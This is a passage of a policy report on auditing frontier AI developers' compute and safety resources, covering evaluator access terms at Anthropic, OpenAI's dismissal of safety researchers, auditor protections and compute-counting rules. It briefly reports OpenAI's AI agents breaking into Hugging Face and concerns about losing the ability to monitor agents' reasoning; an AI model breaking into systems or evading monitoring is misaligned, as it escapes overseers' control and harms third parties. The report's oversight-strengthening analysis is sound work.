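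Audits at higher levels also take longer. Checking one published figure at AAL-1 might take a few weeks. A first AAL-2 audit of a large developer would probably take about three months, since the auditor would have to learn the company's systems before testing them. The two highest levels would probably require the auditor to have a lasting presence inside the company.

A finding can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to periodically review slow-changing things, such as governance, in depth, monitor fast-changing things automatically, and do extra reviews after major events. In a resource audit, budgets and staffing would suit periodic review, and an automated feed could track chip-hours.

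### Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators

Anthropic has published more about its terms of access than most developers have. On 15 October 2026 it described three tiers of outside evaluator, which CNA summarises in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
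| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | — |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The first tier is narrow. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. It told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. That approval right is reasonable when a company starts working with an unfamiliar firm, but an audit body should not accept it for a report meant to reassure the public.

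METR was the only evaluator in the top tier at the time of the announcement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six of its staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This is weaker than a right to interview employees in private, which METR had proposed for all developers the day before the announcement.

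Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (their internal design) are off limits. Clubic adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share details when an assessment needs them, after internal approval.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is excessive, without revealing the redacted text. METR has promised that its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

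These terms would give a resource auditor a good start, but what "employee-like" access includes depends on the employee's role. Someone who assesses the risks of a model has little reason to see cloud invoices, payroll or the finance department's forecasts. A resource auditor would need the access of a financial controller and a cluster administrator as well.

The three exclusions would do less harm. An auditor can separate research from customer service without reading customers' conversations, as long as it can see how many chip-hours went to serving customers. It can also count chip-hours without knowing a model's architecture, although it would lose one way of cross-checking the training compute. Legal privilege needs more care, because a company could copy a lawyer into its discussions of compute and then claim they were confidential legal advice. In litigation, the party withholding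 documents usually has to list the date, author and general subject of each, so that the other side can challenge doubtful claims.

Redaction is a bigger problem for resource audits than for model tests. In its October announcement, Anthropic gave compute and training information as its examples of commercially sensitive material it cannot share publicly. The Indian Express describes an existing contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. In a resource audit, the confidential information may be the finding itself, so a clause like this could let the developer veto its publication. Before the auditor sees any records, the agreement should list the figures the auditor will publish, such as total research compute and the share used for safety.

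The terms also leave METR dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before the company published the terms, arguing that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Anthropic has answered part of that criticism by giving up its veto over METR's reports, but only a law could give METR the power to demand a record that the company refused to show.

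### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, made the staffing objection most bluntly: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that evaluators with this access would also have as much to read as employees do, so a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with risk reviews, training documents and incident reports, and would miss things. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admitted the comparison was imperfect. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of experience.

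Krell still preferred the arrangement to nothing. He called it a pilot and said readers should treat its findings as those of a pilot. He would judge Anthropic by whether the number of embedded evaluators grows as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was more enthusiastic and hoped other developers would copy the arrangement.

Krell is probably right about an audit of everything a developer does, but a resource audit is narrower. METR's other recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of the effort involved. For its November report on the company's pace of development, METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half people worked on it full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which comes to about 28 weeks of one person's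 work. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount, benchmark scores and the use of AI. Six full-time people could do the same amount of work in under five weeks.

METR's assessment began before Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the two as separate in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat. The assessment shows that a small team can obtain figures on compute and staffing. But METR was using those figures to estimate the speed of research, which is less demanding than certifying that the figures are complete.

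Auditors who check a random sample of jobs can calculate how much they might miss. Krell warned that in large security audits the part nobody examines in full becomes "sampling error dressed up as assurance", which is a fair criticism of auditors who instead look wherever they happen to have time. If 1% of a developer's jobs had the wrong label, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 20 minutes a job, two people could check the sample in just over a week. They should also check every very large training run, since a few of these may use much of the compute. Six people with the right mix of skills could probably audit one developer's resources each year if they didn't also have to test its models.

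### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who can explain the records, and that role can be risky. Around the beginning of October 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

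Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

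Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied, and he invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

OpenAI said all three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and declined to discuss the details because they were private employment matters. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the company accused the researchers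 of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not publish. But its employees can't tell either, and employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably tell an auditor as little as possible.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors,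 including METR.

### Protecting employees who speak to auditors

Existing American whistleblower laws are poorly suited to protecting employees who talk to outside auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, to Congress or to a superior. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It covers only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would leave out most accountants and cluster engineers. Neither law expressly protects an employee who answers an outside auditor's questions. An employee who tells an auditor that a project was wrongly labelled as safety work also may not be reporting a crime or a danger.

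British company law has a more useful rule. A company's financial auditor can require any employee to provide information or explanations, and it is an offence to mislead the auditor knowingly or recklessly. This duty also protects employees, who can truthfully tell a manager that the law required them to answer.

A statute on AI audits could adopt this rule and add that confidentiality agreements do not apply to information given to the appointed auditor. Employees should be able to answer questions and volunteer information without asking a manager first. No one else from the company should be in the room during interviews, unless the employee wants a lawyer or colleague there. The auditor should keep the names of its sources out of its report and be careful with details, because a job title may be enough to identify one of fifteen interviewees.

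Protection against dismissal is harder to design, because a company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets. One solution is to require a company that dismisses or demotes an employee within a year of a conversation with the auditor to give written reasons and prove to a court or labour agency that it would have done the same without that conversation. The court could examine confidential evidence in private. If the company lost, it would have to restore the employee's job, pay and any shares that the dismissal had cancelled. AI researchers may have more money at stake in shares than in salary, so compensation for lost wages alone might not reassure them enough to speak to the auditor.

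The company could still require employees to use a secure channel and speak only to named members of the audit team. It could also forbid them to hand over model weights, which a resource auditor doesn't need. Where no statute exists, a developer can write most of these rules into its audit contract and employment policies, and give every employee a copy before the first interview.

### Keeping the company's secrets

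Companies will share more if they trust the auditor not to leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and limits who within the organisation knows what. Its embedded team at Anthropic is bound by confidentiality agreements, and METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Brundage and colleagues suggest two further methods. The company can show its most sensitive records to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict agreement. Alternatively, an AI system can summarise or analyse material that outsiders are not allowed to read. The first method suits compute records well, since two people could check the logs on site and pass only totals to the rest of the team. The second is less suitable for now, because AI agents made errors when investigators used them to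 analyse the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed having their employees observe embedded evaluators, according to The Indian Express. This might prevent leaks, but it would show the company what the auditor was investigating and could discourage staff from talking. A log of the files auditors open would be less intrusive. The company's security team could check it for theft, but the managers whose decisions are under audit should not see it.

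If the auditor works on the company's laptops, the company's data stays on its own systems, but the company could also read the auditor's notes. The auditor should therefore write up interviews and draft findings on its own equipment. If the underlying records may not leave the building, the auditor can take away a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents of a large log, but any later change to the file would change the hash, so a second auditor could confirm that the company had produced the same records again.

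Auditors also need to know what the company has left out of its public reports. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report, along with other non-public data, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A resource auditor should likewise receive the internal calculation behind any figure the developer has published.

An auditor might follow all these precautions and still be unable to show its evidence to readers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not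 discuss. The right places little burden on the company, and every audit contract should include it.

### What the company's internal auditors can do

Many large companies have an internal audit team of employees who check the work of other departments. At a frontier developer, this team could save an outside auditor weeks because it knows which clusters exist, which department holds the invoices and why a project changed its name. It can also find simple mistakes before the outside auditor arrives, such as a cluster that appears in the inventory but has no job logs.

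An internal team that helps prepare for an audit could end up steering it. The team could relabel doubtful jobs shortly before the audit, suggest a convenient week to examine, or coach the people the auditor plans to interview. It might do so in good faith, because its members know the company's point of view better than anyone else's.

A fixed order of work removes most of these opportunities. The internal team first lists every cluster, cloud account and safety budget, and a senior executive signs the list. The team then freezes the logs, and the outside auditor records their hashes. The auditor chooses which weeks, jobs and people to examine only after recording the hashes. If the internal team later finds an error, it adds a dated correction without changing the original entry, so the auditor can check whether the corrections all raise the safety share.

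The internal team should report to the independent directors on the board's audit committee, who should also set the team leader's pay and approve any dismissal. If the team reported to the head of research, it would be checking the allocations of the person who controls its budget.

American rules let outside financial auditors use a company's internal auditors as assistants, under supervision, while British rules have banned this since 2014. The British rule seems better for the first resource audits, when nobody yet knows how reliable the developers' internal teams are. Internal auditors could still explain the systems and fetch records, but outsiders would do all the counting and sorting.

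The company should also be able to correct mistakes in the draft report. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. The internal team could have ten working days to send written comments, each with a supporting document. The auditor would keep the comments and its replies in its working papers, so that anyone rechecking the audit could see which changes the company asked for and which it got.

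## Counting the compute a developer uses

An auditor with the job logs still has to decide which jobs to include in the total. A developer can truthfully report very different totals, depending on whether it counts the training of one model, all of its research, or everything its chips ran.

### Training, research and serving customers

Training compute shows how large a training run was and whether the model crosses a legal threshold. Research compute shows how much the whole company puts into building models, including training runs, experiments, models it never releases, and the production of synthetic data (text or other material that a model generates for training). Compute for serving customers, which engineers call inference, shows how much people use the company's products. A resource auditor needs that figure mainly to check that no research compute has been counted in it.

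Anyone who saw only the final training runs of the models OpenAI released would have missed about nine-tenths of its spending on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, gives $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference that year. It also gives $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI spread over several years, and assumes that this was one year's share of a $2 billion cost. Adding that $2 billion to the training compute brings research and development to about $5 billion. The final training runs, including GPT-4.5's, cost roughly $500 million.

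Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The margins of error are wide. For one MiniMax video model, the estimated training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips are idle more often during experiments.

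Some research jobs look just like serving customers. When a model generates synthetic data, the chips do the same work as when it writes text for a customer, so the auditor has to classify these jobs by purpose. When a developer's own AI agents run experiments, the compute they use is also research compute.

### Two ways to count one training run

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Many large models use only some of them to process each token, and those are the active ones. The developer can estimate the compute from the model's design:

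6 × (4 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (3 × 10¹³ tokens) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting a token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four. If the model had 2 trillion parameters in total, mistakenly using that number in the formula would give 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the correct figure.

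The other method starts from the hardware. If the developer used 50,000 chips for 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds, the calculation is:

50,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 35% × 4.32 million seconds = 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Here 10¹⁵ is each chip's peak speed, close to that of an H100. The 35% is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. They lose the rest mostly to waiting for data and recovering from faults.

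The results differ by about 5%. The formula covers only the arithmetic that the model's design requires, and it leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text. The chips also repeat steps after a crash and often recalculate intermediate results to save memory. Rounding alone could explain the gap, since a utilisation of 33.3% would make the two results equal.

Comparing the two methods can reveal errors only if their inputs are independent. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the formula's answer by the chips' peak capacity. A company that did this would get the same total from both methods, even if its token count was wrong. An auditor should take the token count from the training records, the chip-hours (60 million in this example) from the job logs, and utilisation from the chips' own performance counters.

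Utilisation is the easiest input to get wrong. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The European Commission (2025) assumes 50% in the worked examples in its guidelines on general-purpose models. The run above would come to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 15% utilisation and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 50%.

One of the Commission's examples suggests that its assumption of 50% utilization can be much too high. A language model with one billion parameters took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which the Commission converts into 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total by the design formula, three times as many as for any other model in the guidelines. Either the chips were much less busy than the Commission assumed, or the hours included other work.

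Chips also run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for Nvidia's H800 at 16 bits and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits. The Commission wants developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A company that trained at 8 bits but used the 16-bit speed would therefore underreport its compute by about a third.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose this adds 40% to the first estimate, or 2.88 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is then 1.008 × 10²⁶, just over the American threshold. A law that counted only pretraining would not apply to this model, but the FRONTIER Act would, because it also counts reinforcement learning.

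No estimate is precise enough to settle such a close case. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so the true total here could be from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁶. To allow for this, a legislature could require a report once an estimate reaches 70% of the threshold. The developer in the example would then have to report after pretraining alone.

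The choice between counting operations and counting chip-hours also matters. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, partly because the model spends so much time generating attempts. Denain and Wu give two ranges for its utilisation, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, which shows how little outsiders know about it. At 10% utilisation, the reinforcement learning in the example would need 80 million chip-hours, more than the 60 million for pretraining, although it accounts for only 29% of the operations. An audit report should give both operations and chip-hours.

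### Deciding what belongs in the count

Developers can also lower a total by leaving out some of their compute or costs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles to prevent this. The most important is to count all the compute and technical costs that go into developing a model, even if the final version could in theory have been built without some of them. For example, developers often train several versions and keep the best, and the abandoned versions should count too.

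This principle would also cover distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure excluded the cost of R1, the model V3 had learned from. They also criticise counting guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would let developers omit abandoned versions and recalculated results.

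Two of the principles exempt open models and data that a developer gets free from others, since the compute behind these is hard to trace and anyone can use them. Regulators could still count anything the developer itself had released recently, such as in the previous six months, so that it can't release a half-finished model and then treat it as a free resource. Casper and colleagues also treat formal partners as one developer, so that two companies can't split a project to stay below a threshold.

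The other exemption is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data. To qualify, the developer would have to show that the work did not also make the model more capable. Without this exemption, a developer close to a threshold might cut back on safety work. The exemption makes sense for a legal threshold but not for an audit of safety spending, because the exempt work is what the auditor wants to measure.

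Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates, for instance when a company buys access to another developer's closed model and cannot know how much compute it used, but would require the company to justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report. This may be the most useful of the seven principles for a resource auditor, who could use the items to recalculate the total under a different definition.

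The last two principles are about thresholds. Regulators should set separate ones for cost and compute, because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, it can pay people to write training data, which takes no compute, or generate the data by machine, which costs less but takes a lot of compute. Regulators should also update thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. That seems too often for an audit body that wants to compare one year with the next, unless it recalculates the old figures each time.

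The EU's guidance is narrower. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says that it is not legally binding but will guide enforcement. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but they can leave out the training of teacher models and research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it.

The Commission is as strict about synthetic data as Casper and colleagues. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is public. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, so with samples of equal length and models of equal size, generating the 100 takes 200 units of compute and training on the 10 takes 60. A developer that counted only the chosen samples would report 80 units instead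 of 260. A practical objection is that a company may generate data for several models at once, so any division of the compute between them is partly arbitrary. The itemised report can state how the company divided it.

The table adds hypothetical items to the earlier example, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither source mentions every item, so some entries follow from the general rules.

| Item | Compute | Casper and colleagues | EU guidance |
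|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 72 | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.8 | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 4 | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher model | 50 | Count | Leave out |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | 20 | Count | Leave out |
| Recalculating intermediate results | 7 | Count | Leave out |
| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's answers | 1 | Count | Leave out |
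| Tests for national-security risks | 1 | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | 0.2 | Leave out | Count |
| **Total** | **184** | **182.8** | **105** |

The broader rule gives a total 74% higher than the EU's and two and a half times the figure for pretraining alone. It closes a loophole in the EU's rule, under which a developer could use most of its training compute on a private teacher model and report a modest total for the model it sells. A law covering any company that has trained a model above the threshold, released or not, would also narrow this loophole, because the teacher might exceed the threshold on its own.

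Casper's rule works less well for adding up a whole company's research compute. If one teacher model helped to train five models, its compute would belong in all five totals, and an auditor who added them together would count it five times. The auditor should instead count each job once, including failed experiments, because they are part of the research even if they led to no released model.

The EU is stricter about reused models. A developer that starts from existing parameters must also count the compute that produced them, with no general exception for open models. Under a separate test, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to a law firm's comparison, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). For the model in the table, that threshold would be 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP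 to modify the model and stay below the threshold, although this is three times the compute at which the EU's stricter duties normally begin.

### Efficiency gains and GPT-5

Even a perfect count of compute can be a poor guide to how capable a model is, though for years compute and capability rose together. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to greater scale. Extending a fourfold annual trend from GPT-3, released in 2020, gives 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, took about twice as much.

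Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding, because developers had found better ways to train models after pretraining, especially to reason step by step. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could now match the result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. A threshold based on the older methods would miss the cheaper model.

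Hardware was also a constraint. To continue the trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that this would have taken at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work. OpenAI might have had to commit about half of them to one run for three months.

Critics can fairly cite GPT-5 as a case against measuring only training compute, since its final training run shrank while OpenAI was paying for more experiments. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. An auditor who tracked the company's total compute would have seen it grow.

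The savings from the new methods were also limited. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million becomes $200 million in eight months, and any further increase is as expensive as a larger pretraining run. Developers keep finding other savings, though, and METR's November report on Anthropic showed that a company can speed up without a matching increase in training compute. In a passage quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but it considers this measure the best available option for now.

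### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the result of pretraining instead. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, average these logarithms over the text and reverse the sign. The result is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means the model predicts the text better.

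GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

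OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree not to exceed certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible condition for going further is a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not set a first limit or a date. According to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also did not say who would verify that a developer had met the condition.

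Perplexity's main advantage over a FLOP count is that it reflects gains in efficiency. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, the FLOP count falls but the perplexity stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considered perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", writing in a personal capacity in a comment reproduced by thezvi.

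But perplexity doesn't capture most of the progress in capabilities between 2023 and late 2025. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would have done little to slow OpenAI in those years.

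Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and rivals can't normally use that sample. Microsoft used it with OpenAI's permission and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison worked because both companies divide text into tokens the same way.

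Most developers split text into tokens differently, which can reverse a ranking based on log-perplexity per token. Suppose one model splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, and another splits it into 200 tokens and has 0.95. The second model predicts the text better, because its total over the whole text is 190 and the first model's is 200, even though the first has the lower log-perplexity per token. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte, which corrects for this by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

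The result still depends on the choice of text. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on a test made of code, and one trained on the test itself will do even better. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubted but did not rule out. The scale also has an unknown floor, because no model can predict every token of real text. Pachocki warns that as scores approach the floor, small improvements may correspond to large gains in intelligence, which would make it hard to choose a safe limit.

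An audit body could solve some of these problems by keeping a varied collection of unpublished text, running every developer's base model on it and publishing each model's bits per byte. It would have to replace the text regularly and keep it away from the companies. Perplexity could complement compute figures but not replace them in a resource audit, because a score for one model does not show how many chips the company used or what else it used them for.

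### What compute figures are still good for

Compute figures are still the best way to decide in advance which companies need scrutiny, since a developer can measure a model's perplexity only once the model is at least partly trained. Flagging a company by mistake does limited harm if crossing the threshold leads to an audit or a test rather than a ban. Missing a model is more serious, which is a good reason to set a spending threshold as well.

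Compute counts are useful for checking promises about compute itself and tracking one company over time. If a company's research compute doubles in a year under an unchanged definition, it has greatly expanded its research, even if the definition leaves some compute out. Comparing two companies is riskier, since one may use its chips more efficiently or classify borderline jobs differently.

Measuring compute helps to explain progress seen in other measures. If a developer needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a given score in bits per byte one year and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next, its pretraining has become two and a half times as efficient. A regulator who saw only the falling FLOP count might think the company was slowing down. If the regulator saw only better scores, it could not tell whether they came from more chips or better methods, and a limit on chips would restrain only the progress that came from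 more chips.

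## Checking the compute figures

A developer can follow every counting rule and still report a false total if its records are incomplete. To detect omissions, an auditor has to compare the total with evidence that the developer does not fully control, some of which is public.

### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed outside estimates in its AI Chip Users explorer, which it launched on 9 September 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a range for the computing capacity available to each of five developers at the end of 2025. The ranges are in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic counts as two. According to Epoch AI's models, each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

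| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
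| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about two data-centre sites |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales. The estimate depends heavily on that mix. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding computer equipment, while the newer GB200 draws 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much work. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s.

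Epoch AI checked the result against a second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, which came to 1.64 million. The two methods were further apart for the end of 2024, with estimates of 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. A year of monthly invoices would probably settle the question.

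For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is estimating how the parent company divides its chips. Google's finance chief said around half of its AI compute served its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 20% to 60% of the cloud half and 40% to 80% of the rest, and admits to "significant guesswork". Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab has a share of 33% to 80%.

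These figures measure capacity, some of which may be idle. The Anthropic estimate includes the chips on which cloud companies run Claude for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them, but the OpenAI estimate leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Including or excluding these chips could change either company's total by 10% to 25%.

Outside estimates can therefore expose only large errors. If OpenAI had reported one million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, an auditor would have had good reason to ask why the figure was below the entire estimated range. But a hidden run on 50,000 H100s would use less than 3% of the compute in the central estimate, far too little to notice.

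### Reconciling the records

Internal records allow a closer check. According to the job logs, the training run in the earlier example used 50,000 chips for 50 days, or 60 million chip-hours. The auditor asks the cloud company directly for its invoices, as financial auditors ask a bank to confirm a balance, and the invoices show 90 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the logged work should have used 84 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, but the meter shows 126 GWh, enough for 90 million chip-hours. The logs therefore appear to omit 30 million chip-hours, a third of the total.

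The gap matters because, at the same efficiency as the logged run, 30 million chip-hours would produce about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the level at which the EU's stricter duties begin.

The invoices and the meter reading could both be high for unrelated and innocent reasons, even though they seem to confirm each other. A meter at the entrance to the building also records cooling and electrical losses, which Epoch AI assumes raise total consumption to between 1.1 and 1.7 times that of the computer equipment. At 1.5 times, the expected 84 GWh becomes exactly 126 GWh. The invoices might be high because the developer reserved chips that it never used.

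| Possible explanation | Which record it explains | Next request |
|---|---|---|
| **Innocent** | | |
| The meter includes cooling and electrical losses | Meter | Readings from the power units that feed the servers |
| The developer paid for idle chips | Invoices, and a little of the electricity | The cloud company's record of idle hours |
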